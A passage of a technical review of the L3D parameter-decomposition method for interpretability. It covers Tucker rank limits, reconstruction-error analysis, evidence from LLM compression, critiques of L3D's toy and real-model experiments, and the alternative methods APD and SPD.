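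For example, the rank-two matrix $M$ from earlier has an output factor with columns $(1,2,2)$ and $(2,1,-2)$, an input factor with columns $(2,2,1)$ and $(2,-1,-2)$, and a core with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. For $\delta=(1,0,1)$ and $h=(1,1,0)$, the compressed lists are $(3,0)$ and $(4,1)$, and the coefficient is $2\times3\times4 + 1\times0\times1 = 24$. Computing $\delta^\top M h$ with the full matrix gives the same answer.

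At L3D's settings, this method saves memory but takes more arithmetic. For a text of 16 tokens, it takes about 215,000 multiplications per matrix and direction, compared with 65,536 for a dot product between a full gradient and a full direction. It takes fewer multiplications than the dot product only when the rank is below about 8, the width divided by twice the number of tokens.

*LeSTD* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reordering to run compressed language models. It stores a layer's attention weights in Tucker form, compresses each token's activations once, and reuses the result for every attention head, so it never rebuilds the weight matrices.

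### How much a rank limit discards

For a single matrix, the Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest possible loss. If $X$ has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, then the closest matrix of rank $r$ keeps the first $r$ terms of the SVD, and

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}\hat X\le r}\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2 = \sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, cite the more general version due to Mirsky: the same truncation is also the best under any other norm that rotations leave unchanged, including the one that measures the largest effect on any input of length one.

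An array with more modes has a set of singular values for each unfolding. If $\sigma_{n,i}$ is the $i$-th singular value of the unfolding along mode $n$, truncating with HOSVD gives an error of at most

$$\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2 \le \sum_{n=1}^{d}\ \sum_{i>R_n}\sigma_{n,i}^2 .$$

HOSVD projects one mode after another, and each projection adds a squared error of at most the sum of the squared singular values discarded for that mode. By the Eckart–Young theorem, any array of the chosen Tucker rank has a squared error at least as large as each of these $d$ sums, so HOSVD's total squared error is at most $d$ times the smallest possible. Taking the square root gives the factor of $\sqrt d$ mentioned earlier.

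The bound can be loose. For example, a 3-by-3-by-3 array with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3, 2 and 1 in every mode. Cutting it to Tucker rank [2, 2, 2] discards the singular value of 1 in each mode, so the bound on the squared error is 3. The actual squared error is 1, because all three discarded singular values come from the same entry.

The theorem also sets a minimum error for directions trained within the rank limit, as L3D's are. No direction of rank 25 can be closer to a circuit's true direction than the truncated SVD of that true direction. The minimum error depends almost entirely on how fast the singular values fall, as the following 256-by-256 matrices show when cut to rank 25.

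| Singular values | Squared norm lost | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All equal, as in the identity | 90% | 95% |
| Proportional to $i^{-0.2}$ | 77% | 88% |
| Proportional to $1/i$ | 2% | 15% |
| Each half the one before | less than $10^{-14}$ | about $3\times10^{-8}$ |

In the last case, rank 25 is far more than necessary, since the error is already 3% at rank 5. The second case is realistic for trained weights. Zagitov and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to weights from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. They stacked the experts' matrices into three-way arrays and found exponents of about 0.2 along the input mode in the middle layers and 0.05 or less along the expert mode.

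A weight matrix's singular values can decay slowly even when those of each circuit decay quickly. For example, the singular values of the 256 × 256 identity matrix are all equal, but the matrix is a sum of 256 outer products, each of which could belong to a different rank-one circuit. For L3D, the relevant spectrum is that of a single circuit's direction, which is unknown before training.

### Where a reconstruction error comes from

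L3D's loss combines several kinds of failure in one number. Chrisman and colleagues report an error of 40% for the language model and suggest that 100 directions may be too few. The rank limit could equally be responsible, or top-k selection. To see how the three can look alike, consider three imaginary decompositions:

- Every gradient is a multiple of one direction whose singular values halve at each step, but the limit is rank one.
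- There are four equally common kinds of gradient, perpendicular to each other and equally long, but only three directions to learn.
- Every gradient is the sum of four perpendicular directions of equal length, and L3D has learned all four, but top-k selection keeps three.

Each decomposition loses a quarter of the squared norm over a batch, so the reconstruction error is 50% of the norm. The remedies differ, though, and adding more directions would not help in the third case.

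*Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores attention weights in Tucker form and sets most of the core's entries to zero. When the factor matrices have orthonormal columns, the squared error of this compression is exactly the sum of two parts, one from the component of the weights outside the space that the factors span and the other from the zeroed core entries.

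A similar split works for L3D, even though its directions aren't perpendicular. Let $P$ project a gradient onto the span of all the directions, and let $P_S$ project it onto the span of those that top-k selection keeps. Then

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert^2 = \lVert g-Pg\rVert^2 + \lVert Pg-P_Sg\rVert^2 + \lVert P_Sg-\hat g\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error that no combination of the directions could remove. The second is the error from leaving some directions out, and the third is the error from using the wrong coefficients on those that remain. The three errors are perpendicular, so the total squared error is the sum of their squares.

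For example, let the directions be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$, with rows of $V^{in}$ equal to $(1,-0.75,0)$ and $(0,1.25,0)$. For the gradient $(1,2,1)$, the coefficients are −0.5 and 2.5. If L3D keeps only the second, it rebuilds $(1.5,2,0)$, with a squared error of 1.25. Of this, 1 comes from the third entry, which is zero in both directions, and 0.16 comes from dropping the first direction. The remaining 0.09 comes from keeping the coefficient at 2.5 when the best value for the second direction alone is 2.2.

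L3D also restricts the rank of $V^{in}$, which computes the coefficients. When directions overlap, a row of $V^{in}$ may have to combine several of them to compute one direction's coefficient correctly, so it can need a rank well above 25 even if every circuit has low rank.

This split needs no retraining, but it treats the learned directions as fixed. In the earlier example with $v_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and the gradient $(4,4)$, the formula assigns the whole error to selection, even though training could remove it by turning $v_1$ towards $(1,1)$. The first term may be large because the rank is too low or because there are too few directions, and finding out which requires retraining L3D with one setting changed at a time.

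| Run | Rank limit | Directions | Fraction kept | Average kept per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published setting | 25 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| No rank limit | 256 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| More directions | 25 | 400 | 0.025 | 10 |
| More kept | 25 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| All three changes | 256 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

When the number of directions rises, the fraction has to fall so that L3D keeps the same number per text. With 400 directions and the fraction still at 0.1, L3D would keep 40 per text instead of 10, and it would be unclear whether the extra directions or the larger number kept per text had lowered the error. Chrisman and colleagues tested different numbers of directions on the network that squares its inputs. If they kept the fraction at 0.1, as they did elsewhere, their test has this problem.

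The settings also interact, so the sweep should include all eight combinations of the three changes. Two directions of rank 25 can cover a circuit of rank 50, but they take up two of the top-k places, so a rank problem may disappear when L3D has more directions and keeps more of them. Each combination needs several random starts, since L3D can get stuck in local minima, and the error should be measured on texts outside the training set. Even the largest run would need only about 3.4 GB for the two maps and their optimiser.

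If removing the rank limit barely changes the error, runs at ranks of 1, 5 and 10 would show how much lower the limit could be. If removing it reduces the error a lot, runs at ranks between 25 and 256 would show whether the improvement levels off, as it would if the singular values fall rapidly, or continues up to full rank.

### Choosing ranks in advance

Compression methods can choose a rank by examining the matrix first. A common rule keeps enough singular values to retain a set share of the squared norm. Chen and colleagues try many pairs of ranks for each layer, work out how many core entries the storage budget still allows for each pair, and choose the pair with the lowest estimated error. Higher ranks make more patterns available but leave room for fewer combinations of them.

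The best ranks also differ between layers. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) sets truncation ranks layer by layer and reports that redundancy varies significantly across layers. The gain from adapting ranks to each layer may be modest. In *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026), replacing uniform, hand-set ranks with predicted ones made the model slightly faster at similar quality.

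L3D could instead do a pilot run with a generous rank limit, compute the singular values of each learned direction from its small core, and use them to set a limit for each matrix. The query, key, value and output matrices might need quite different ranks, although L3D gives all four the same one. L3D's loss does not push unnecessary singular values to zero, so a direction may have 25 sizeable ones simply because the limit allowed 25. A better check is to truncate the direction further and see whether the error on new texts rises.

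A rank limit that is too low can also produce a misleading list of circuits. The copying circuit from earlier, an identity matrix, would need at least eleven directions of rank 25. Suppose most of the features it copies are rare, and the features copied by each direction tend to occur together. One direction might then copy features found in texts about animals, and another those in texts about food. Each direction would be inactive on most texts, and its top examples would have an obvious theme. A reader would reasonably report eleven circuits, even though the network applies a single rule to everything it copies.

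If raising the rank limit makes the pieces merge, the limit caused the split. Pieces that stay apart may still belong to one mechanism, because top-k selection also favors splitting. For example, suppose a text's gradient in two dimensions is the outer product of $(1,0)$ with itself. The piece of the identity that copies this one feature reconstructs the gradient exactly, while the whole identity, used as a single direction, leaves an error of 71% because half of it concerns the other feature. Given enough directions, L3D would therefore tend to split the identity even without a rank limit.

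If the boundaries between the pieces move from one training run to another while the pieces together cover the same space, the boundaries probably reflect the method rather than the network. Stable boundaries are weaker evidence of separate circuits, because features that occur together in the data could also make the boundaries stable.

### What Tucker truncation does to language models

Work on compressing language models is the largest source of evidence on how limiting rank affects a working network. Researchers truncate the trained weights in this work, not the directions of individual circuits, so the results can't establish what rank a circuit needs. The results do show that the size of a truncation error is a poor predictor of its effects.

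Early reports of how much accuracy is lost to compression varied widely. *Characterizing the Accuracy – Efficiency Trade-off of Low-rank Decomposition in Language Models* (2024) found that Tucker decomposition could make models 9% smaller but lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 10 percentage points. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes a much better result for BERT-base, an early language model. A Tucker version with 1.9 million parameters instead of 86 million averaged 80.8% on a set of language tasks, down from 83%.

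Chen and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures. They compressed only the attention matrices, without retraining, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Llama-3-8B has a perplexity of 6.1 before compression. A plain Tucker decomposition, which tries only to keep the weights close to their original values, raises it to 8.7 when it keeps 60% of the storage and to 29.9 when it keeps 20%. Chen and colleagues' method raises it to 6.6 and 10.4 for the same storage.

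Much of the difference comes from how the two methods measure error. Chen and colleagues scale each error in the weights by the activations that reach it, so an error counts for more if it affects the layer's output on real inputs. On Qwen2.5-7B, at 20% of the storage, removing this scaling raised perplexity from 12.5 to 221. L3D's gradients contain the activations as a factor, so its loss also gives more weight to input patterns that actually occur.

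Absolute figures don't carry over well between papers, so comparisons within one paper are safer. For GPT-J with 40% of its attention storage, Li and colleagues report a perplexity of 49.6 for LeSTD, while Chen and colleagues measured 10.3 with their adapted version of the method.

Zagitov and colleagues found that, at equal compression, the Tucker and related formats they tested never beat methods that factorise ordinary matrices. Chen and colleagues found that their joint decomposition did beat a matrix-by-matrix version that used the same weighting. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues do not compress the mode that indexes attention heads, so every head has its own slice of the core.

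Another experiment by Zagitov and colleagues suggests that this choice matters. In GPT-OSS-20B, another mixture-of-experts model, they compared two sets of Tucker ranks that take the same storage. The first kept all 32 patterns along the expert mode, with ranks of 1,720 and 2,664 for the other two modes. The second cut the expert patterns to 20 to raise the other ranks to 2,496 and 2,880, and it did worse on every benchmark. The experts evidently didn't share a small set of patterns, which is also a reason to be wary of making L3D's directions share their factors.

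Super weights are an extreme case of the mismatch between size and importance. Removing just one of these weights can raise a model's perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Zagitov and colleagues applied SVD to the matrix that contains one in LLaMA 2 7B and found that they had to keep at least 1,500 singular values to restore that single entry. Restoring all the weights that another method had marked as critical took nearly the full rank. A small matrix shows how this can happen. If its singular values are 10, 5 and 1, dropping the last loses only 0.8% of the squared norm, but an input that lies entirely along the third right singular vector then produces no output.

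### Why keeping accuracy is not keeping a mechanism

A compressed model that scores well may not compute its answers the way the original did. Some mechanisms matter too rarely to change an average score much. If a circuit runs on one input in a thousand, removing it can lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The accuracy a compressed model keeps can also differ sharply between tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, four models with seven or eight billion parameters and 40% of the attention storage kept 86–93% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, but only 12–55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Llama-3-8B fell from 73.5% to 66.8% on the multiple-choice tasks and from 43.5% to about 10% on GSM8K. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept 99% of its multiple-choice accuracy and 85% of its GSM8K accuracy.

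Other parts of a network can make up for what compression removes. Chen and colleagues adjust the attention output matrix after compressing the query, key and value matrices, so that the block's output stays close to the original. For Llama-3-8B at 20% of the storage, perplexity is 10.4 with this adjustment and 29.5 without it. This is sensible for compression, but the adjustment changes what the output matrix does, so the low perplexity is partly due to a mechanism that the original model did not have.

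Removing a mechanism can even raise accuracy. Zagitov and colleagues discuss LASER, a method that removes small singular values from selected weight matrices and sometimes improves performance on reasoning tasks. One hypothesis is that the removed parts held competing answers that had suppressed weakly learned facts. If so, the truncation raised the benchmark score by deleting something the network used.

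Testing whether a rank limit preserves a circuit therefore requires examining the circuit's own effects. One could take the directions from the run without a rank limit in the sweep above, truncate each to rank 25, move the network by the same amount along the original and truncated versions, and compare the changes in output for each text. The texts on which the original direction has the most impact would show whether truncation preserves the circuit's function. Texts on which it has no effect matter just as much, because truncation can remove parts of the direction that cancel out others there, and the truncated version would then disturb computations that the original did not affect.

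## Experiments with low-rank parameter directions

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy networks with known circuits, then on one block each of a language model and an image classifier. L3D separated the toy circuits well, but no test showed that it can recover a circuit that needs a rank above one. The evidence for the two real models is mostly lists of examples.

| Network | Directions | Rank | Reconstruction error | Squared norm lost |
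|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon network: 5 features, 2 hidden neurons | 5 | 1 | 19% | 3.6% |
| Overlapping circuits: 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons | 10 | 1 | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Grouped features: 30 inputs in groups of five | 8 | several, including 1, 3 and 5 | plotted only | – |
| Squaring network: 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers | 5 | 2 | 32% | 10% |
| TinyStories-8M, attention block | 100 | 25 | 40% | 16% |
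| MobileNet-v3-small, convolutional block | 100 | a tenth of each dimension | 23% | 5% |

The last column is the square of the error. The toy decompositions all used 1,000 samples in batches of 32, covered every weight and bias, and kept 10% of the coefficients ($k=0.1$). Input strengths ranged from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 for the squaring network. The paper gives a sparsity of 0.05, which presumably means each feature is present on 5% of inputs.

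### Circuits of rank one

On the pentagon network, L3D found one direction for each feature, containing the weights that encode the feature in the two hidden neurons and the weights that decode it. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are present together. They expect the error to shrink in larger networks, which can fit more directions that are nearly perpendicular.

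Interference probably isn't the whole story. If each feature is present 5% of the time, only about one in ten of the inputs that contain any feature contains two or more. The bias is another likely source of error. When feature 1 is present alone at strength $x$, the gradient is proportional to

$$(x\,W_1,\; x\,W_1,\; 1),$$

where the three parts belong to the encoding weights, the decoding weights and the bias. The weight part shrinks with $x$ and the bias part doesn't, so a strong and a weak example of the same feature have gradients that point in different directions. No single direction can match both. If the feature directions have length one, the network reproduces $x$ exactly and the reference output is zero, the best direction still leaves an error of about 13%. That would be a little under half of the squared error in the published result, and neither a higher rank nor a wider network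 would remove it. Repeating the decomposition without the biases would show whether this is right.

The second network has the same design but learns to output $AX$, where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. (The paper says it has "5 hidden layers", but the design implies one hidden layer of five neurons.) Every input affects every output, so the computations for all ten inputs share the weights into each output. This is circuit superposition, which the pentagon network lacks. Each of L3D's ten directions corresponded to one input.

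Chrisman and colleagues then tried to recover the coefficients in $A$ from the directions. The columns of a rank-one direction's decoding part are all multiples of one pattern, so the researchers used only the largest column. They multiplied it by the matching encoding weight, compared the result with the true coefficients, and found a high correlation ($r^2=0.92$).

That is good evidence that L3D separated the ten inputs, but weaker evidence that it read the coefficients from the weights, because the gradient contains the network's output. For the decoding weights, the gradient is the difference between the output and the reference output, times the hidden activations. About 60% of references contain none of the ten features, so their output is close to zero and the difference is nearly the output itself. With one input present, that output is a multiple of the matching column of $A$. One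 could get the same column by running the network on that input and recording its output.

The paper cites the lower error here, 6.4%, as a sign that interference falls as networks grow. But the two networks differ in ways other than size. L3D kept an average of one direction per sample here and half a direction for the pentagon network, and the larger weights here make the bias a smaller part of each gradient.

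### Five inputs that act together

The third toy model was meant to contain circuits of higher rank. It has 30 inputs in six groups of five. The inputs in a group are always present or absent together, but each has its own strength. Chrisman and colleagues expected six circuits of rank five. They gave L3D eight directions because training with six often got stuck, and they tried several ranks.

With a rank of 3, L3D found one direction for each group and never used the other two in the final round of training. Decompositions with higher and lower ranks found similar directions. A rank of 1 reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as a rank of 5, which the paper calls interesting but does not explain.

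One possible explanation is that inputs that are active together share a dominant gradient direction. In a simplified case that can be worked out exactly, one weight matrix copies five inputs to five outputs, each input varies independently between 0 and 1, and the reference output is zero. For an input $x$, the gradient of the squared distance is $2xx^\top$. This gradient has rank one, as gradients for a single input generally do in ordinary layers. *GradMetaNet* (2025) derives the same property, token by token, for every part of a transformer.

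L3D has to rebuild all these gradients as multiples of one fixed matrix, if it gives the group one direction. The best such matrix has 1 on the diagonal and about 0.79 everywhere else. It has full rank, but its largest singular value is 20 times the others, because the inputs are never negative and so all contain the pattern $(1,1,1,1,1)$ to some degree. The errors are almost the same:

- the best direction of any rank leaves 55.5%;
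- the best direction of rank one leaves 56.1%.

The two ranks should be even harder to tell apart in the actual test, which used the same set-up as the previous network. All the coefficients in $A$ are positive in that set-up, so the outputs also share a dominant pattern.

If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about the rank of the circuits. A direction of rank five can contain five patterns, but L3D multiplies the whole direction by one coefficient, so the patterns always scale together. A circuit whose five inputs vary separately needs several coefficients, and therefore several directions. The two spare directions could have captured some of the variation within a group, but they went unused.

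Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are others. The rank-five runs have more parameters to fit and may have stopped further from their optimum. The network may also compress each group into fewer than five hidden dimensions, in which case rank five was the wrong rank to expect. The singular values of the learned rank-five directions would help distinguish these explanations. If each direction has one large singular value and four small ones, the dominant pattern is the likely cause.

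Changing the inputs to range from −1 to 1 would also make the gap between full rank and rank one easier to see. The shared pattern would vanish, and in the simplified case the best errors would be 89% for full rank and 95% for rank one. However, one direction per group would be inadequate at either rank.

A few months after L3D, *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introduction to stochastic parameter decomposition, described a more direct test of rank than any of L3D's published tests. It uses a pentagon network with an extra 2-by-2 identity matrix between its two layers. Every input passes through this matrix, which has rank two, so the mechanism clearly needs rank two.

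### A network that squares its inputs

The first three networks are linear apart from a ReLU, so a gradient describes them well over fairly long distances. The fourth network squares each of its five inputs. It has four hidden layers of ten neurons and uses GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. L3D used five directions of rank 2 for this network. Each direction corresponded to the path from one input through the layers to its square, but the error was 32%.

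Chrisman and colleagues mainly blame top-k selection. With five directions and $k=0.1$, L3D keeps an average of half a direction per sample, and they suggest that $k$ should have been at least 0.2. The pentagon network had exactly the same allowance, though, and its error was 19%. (The allowance may be tighter here. On an input with no features, the ReLUs in the pentagon network are off and the gradient is zero, so L3D needs no coefficients for it. GeLU units let small signals through, so the squaring network can have a gradient even then.)

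A squaring circuit may also use some neurons for positive $x$ and others for negative $x$, which is the natural design because GeLU blocks most negative signals. The gradients for $x=0.5$ and $x=-0.5$ would then point in quite different directions even though both belong to the same circuit, so a single direction could not match both at any rank.

A second experiment is consistent with this. Keeping the rank at 1, Chrisman and colleagues decomposed the network into 3, 5, 10 and 15 directions. With three, L3D covered only three of the five inputs. With 10 and 15, the error fell and each direction in use still served only one input, so some circuits must have been split across several directions. But this test has the problem described in the last section. L3D kept a fixed fraction of the directions for each sample, so it kept five times as many with 15 as with three.

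### Moving the weights along a direction

If a parameter direction belongs to one circuit, moving the parameters along it should change that circuit's outputs but not those of other circuits. Chrisman and colleagues tested this on the pentagon and squaring networks, using 1,000 generated inputs each time.

In the pentagon network, moving the parameters along a direction mainly affected inputs that contained the direction's feature, and slightly affected inputs whose features interfere with it. Moving far enough switched the feature's output off completely.

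An idealised version of that network, a regular pentagon with a bias of −0.31, illustrates the distances involved. Consider a direction of length one whose encoding and decoding parts are each 0.5 times feature 1's direction and whose bias part is 0.71, close to the best proportions in the calculation above. Moving by −0.43 along this direction reduces feature 1's output from 0.69 to zero and leaves the outputs unchanged for inputs that contain only one other feature. Moving by +0.4 doubles feature 1's output to 1.41, but an input that contains only a neighbouring feature at full strength now also produces 0.35 in position 1, where it should produce nothing. Beyond about +0.44 the bias itself becomes positive, and even an empty input produces an output.

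Here the safe distance depends on which way one moves along an L3D direction. The sign of the direction is arbitrary, so a user would have to try both ways.

The squaring network is the harder test, because its gradients change as the weights move. Small and medium steps had a large effect on the matching output and a minor effect on the others. Larger steps began to change unrelated outputs, but the ratio of relevant to irrelevant change stayed "very high". The paper shows this in plots and does not give numbers for the ratio or the step size at which the side effects begin. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along two directions at once, the two matching outputs changed largely independently.

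These results make it more plausible that local gradients can find usable directions in a nonlinear network. But this network has only five circuits, which share no inputs or outputs, so side effects have few places to appear. The paper includes no such experiments on the language or image model. Instead, it uses gradients to list the outputs that would change fastest for a very small step along each direction, which doesn't show what larger steps would do.

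### The attention block

For the language model, Chrisman and colleagues trained L3D on 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. They chose an attention block because sparse autoencoders have had trouble with attention, and a middle layer so that the directions would not line up with individual input words or match next-word predictions perfectly. The main text gives the layer as 7 and the appendix gives it as 4. Layer 4 better fits the description of a middle layer, because the model's eight layers are numbered from zero, which would make layer 7 the last.

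To interpret the directions, they took 10,000 new texts and listed the five on which each direction had the most impact, averaged over ten references. Some of the patterns are very clear:

| Direction | Share of texts using it | Typical end of text | Predicted next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2% | "Thank" | you |
| 71 | 8% | "Lily and" | Ben, Tom |
| 18 | 6% | "shaking his" | head |
| 21 | 9% | "They went to the" | hospital, doctor |
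| 98 | 5% | "asked Fl" | uffy |

The main table shows ten directions, which the paper describes as cherry-picked. The appendix lists all 100. Many of the others are just as easy to name, but the most frequently used ones are harder. The top examples for direction 76, which L3D used on 41% of texts, mostly involve playing in a park, with predicted words such as "in", "and" and "with". Directions 48 and 82, used on 36% and 26% of texts, have no obvious theme.

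The full list also contains near-duplicates. Directions 8, 19, 63, 65 and 97 mostly predict "not" after "did" or "does". Directions 77 and 96 predict "idea" after "had an", and directions 0 and 81 predict "day" after "From that". These may be separate circuits that predict the same word, or one circuit that L3D has split. A rank limit and top-k selection can both cause splitting, as the copying example in the last section showed. The angles between the five "not" directions would be a good first check, but the paper doesn't report them.

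The directions still lined up with next words, even though they came from a middle layer. The method makes this likely because every gradient includes the derivative of the divergence with respect to the output. The gradients for two texts with the same likely next word therefore have something in common, whatever the attention block contributed. A list of texts ending in "Thank" shows when a direction matters, but not which earlier words the block attends to or what it copies from them, which is what one would want to know about an attention circuit. Chrisman and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask whether we learn more from a circuit that can be described only by its end results than from the feature it computes.

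The percentages in the table need careful interpretation as evidence of sparsity. Across all 100 directions they average 10%, because $k=0.1$ forces L3D to keep ten directions per text on average. Only the spread comes from the model and the data, and it is wide, from under 1% for direction 84 (the name after "a little girl named") to 41% for direction 76.

### The convolutional block

The image test used 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. L3D's error was 23%, but 40 of the 100 directions were never active. An average of ten directions were kept per image, so each of the remaining 60 was used on about one image in six.

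Some of these directions have a recognisable theme. Direction 13 most affects the outputs for kinds of chair, direction 2 mainly those for whales, and direction 48 mostly those for big cats. Chrisman and colleagues also report directions for certain colours, backgrounds and animal faces. Other directions affect a broad mixture of classes. Direction 84, which is used on 58% of images, affects the outputs for folding chairs, ticks, snakes and table lamps, among others.

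The directions seemed less interpretable than the language model's, although the reconstruction error was lower. Reconstruction error evidently doesn't measure interpretability, at least across models. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that some directions respond to shapes that are hard to spot in whole images, and suggest highlighting the pixels responsible. The choice of images may also have contributed. The classifier's outputs are ImageNet categories, but the gradients and reference outputs were computed on CIFAR images, which are unlike the images those categories were designed for.

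Chrisman and colleagues suggest reviving the inactive directions with an extra loss term that researchers use for the same problem in sparse autoencoders. The 40 directions may have been unnecessary, which would mean the block has fewer circuits than L3D allowed for. But if they had merely stopped learning, the error could probably be lower.

### Settings and baselines

L3D used the same sparsity setting, $k=0.1$, in every experiment, whether it learned five directions or a hundred. Chrisman and colleagues kept it fixed for consistency and acknowledge that it was probably too low for some networks. In Rosser's later work on training gradients, the results depended heavily on the sparsity penalty. At 0.1, each of the 500 learned directions drew on about 100 of the 5,000 training documents. At 0.01, each drew on about 2,500 and mixed unrelated behaviours, and at 1, every coefficient was zero.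 L3D controls sparsity differently, so its results may be less sensitive to $k$, but the experiments didn't test other values.

The ranks weren't tuned either. Ranks were compared only on the grouped features, and for the reasons above, that comparison may not have measured the rank of the circuits. Each real model had one rank setting and no full-rank run. Computing resources can't have been much of an obstacle to a full-rank run on the image block, since the Tucker form saves so little there. The real-model results therefore don't show whether the rank limit was harmless, helpful or a major cause of the error.

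Another useful baseline would be to find the ten perpendicular directions that best fit all the gradients together, use the same ten for every text, and measure the error. If the error were close to 40%, L3D's ability to choose a different ten for each text would add little. A further baseline would be to run L3D on gradients from an untrained copy of the model. Any directions that still had neat top examples would reflect regularities in the text.

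The paper also doesn't report whether the errors were measured on training samples or new ones, or how much they vary across random initializations. For the language model, L3D trained about 12 million parameters on 10,000 texts, so the error on new texts could well be higher.

Chrisman and colleagues call their results on real models preliminary and primarily qualitative, and say they used minimal compute and little tuning. The experiments still show that the method runs on real networks and that many of the directions it finds have consistent top examples.

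### Replications and later uses

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of L3D or applied it to another model, although its code is public and the experiments are small. Christensen and Smith described the method, including its Tucker decompositions, in late 2025 but built on stochastic parameter decomposition instead. So did L3D co-authors Bushnaq and Sharkey. The newest method in that line is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues used to decompose a small language model. That model has four layers, according to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), while L3D covered a single block.

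Chrisman and colleagues proposed two extensions. One is to fine-tune a model only along chosen directions, such as those involved in flattery or refusal, and compare the result with other steering methods. The other is to replace the random references with matched pairs of samples that isolate one behaviour. No one seems to have tried either with L3D.

Rosser's method is the most similar to L3D, though Rosser's paper doesn't cite L3D. Both methods move a model's weights along directions learned from gradients, but they restrict rank in different places. Rosser takes gradients only for small rank-8 adapters added to the model's query and value matrices, so the learned directions are also low-rank.

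Some of its findings resemble L3D's. Grammar correction appeared as three directions and code generation as five, like L3D's five directions for "not". The directions also grouped documents more by the kind of response, such as a yes-or-no answer or a bulleted list, than by topic.

Rosser also measured the average similarity between the gradients of a direction's top 20 documents, which readers of L3D have to judge from lists of examples. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, only 43 of the 500 directions scored above 0.1, and the paper describes most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. A high score didn't guarantee a strong effect. The direction for yes-or-no answers scored 0.65 but raised their frequency by only 12 percentage points, while the one for bulleted lists scored 0.10 but produced the largest increase of the five tested. If the same holds for L3D, the neat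 examples for "Thank" and "Lily and" are a poor guide to the effect of moving the model's weights along those directions.

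## Rank penalties and rank-one pieces as alternatives

L3D needs a rank limit for each direction before training starts, but the other main parameter decomposition methods don't. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) gives every component full rank and penalises rank during training. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) and its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), learn rank-one pieces that researchers can group afterwards. In all three methods, the pieces have to add up to the trained weights.

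### A penalty on singular values

Braun and colleagues introduced APD in January 2025. It represents a network's weights by components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each of them a parameter direction as large as the whole network, and trains them with three losses:

- The sum of the components should equal the trained weights.
- A few components should be enough for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the top $k$ across a batch, runs the network on the sum of those alone, and compares the output with the original.
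- The components in use should be simple.

The simplicity loss for an input $x$ is

$$L_{\text{simple}}(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1,$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is in use and 0 if it isn't, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of the component's part in weight matrix $l$. The inner sum is a power of what mathematicians call a Schatten norm.

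Braun and colleagues wanted to minimise rank, but rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. The Schatten penalty, which sums the singular values raised to the power $p$, is a smoother substitute. With $p=0.5$, a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has a penalty of $2+1.41+1=4.41$. A fourth singular value of 0.01 would add 0.1, ten times its own size, so the penalty tends to push small singular values all the way to zero. As $p$ approaches 0, the contribution of each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank.

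One component can therefore have rank one while another has rank fifty. However, the penalty also falls when singular values shrink without lowering the rank. Making all three values in the example 10% smaller reduces the penalty by 5%, which pushes APD toward components that are too small.

The larger problem is memory, since every component takes as much as the network itself. Bigger networks presumably contain more mechanisms, so Braun and colleagues estimate that memory use grows with the square of the number of weights in the worst case. VPD later found about 10,000 pieces in a language model with 28 million weights outside its embedding. Storing a full-size APD component for each would take 280 billion numbers, or more than a terabyte before counting the optimiser. Braun and colleagues suggested restricting components to a lower rank and fewer layers, and L3D's Tucker form restricts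 the rank.

APD is also hard to tune. If $k$ is too high, APD spreads one computation over several components, and the right value of $k$ is rarely known for a real network.

### Rank-one pieces with learned importance

SPD followed in June 2025. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_cv_c^\top .$$

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. The pentagon network's matrix, for example, has rank two but five subcomponents, one for each column. Each subcomponent requires only one number for each row of the matrix and one for each column.

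Instead of a top-$k$ rule, SPD learns how important each subcomponent is on each input. A very small network measures how much of the pattern $v_c$ the input to the matrix contains, and from that predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays as it is, and one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. Training requires the network to give its original output whatever the draw. Masking every matrix at once makes this signal noisy, so a second version of the loss masks only one matrix at a time.

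With these losses alone, SPD could mark every subcomponent as important on every input and remove nothing. A further penalty therefore pushes all the importances towards zero.

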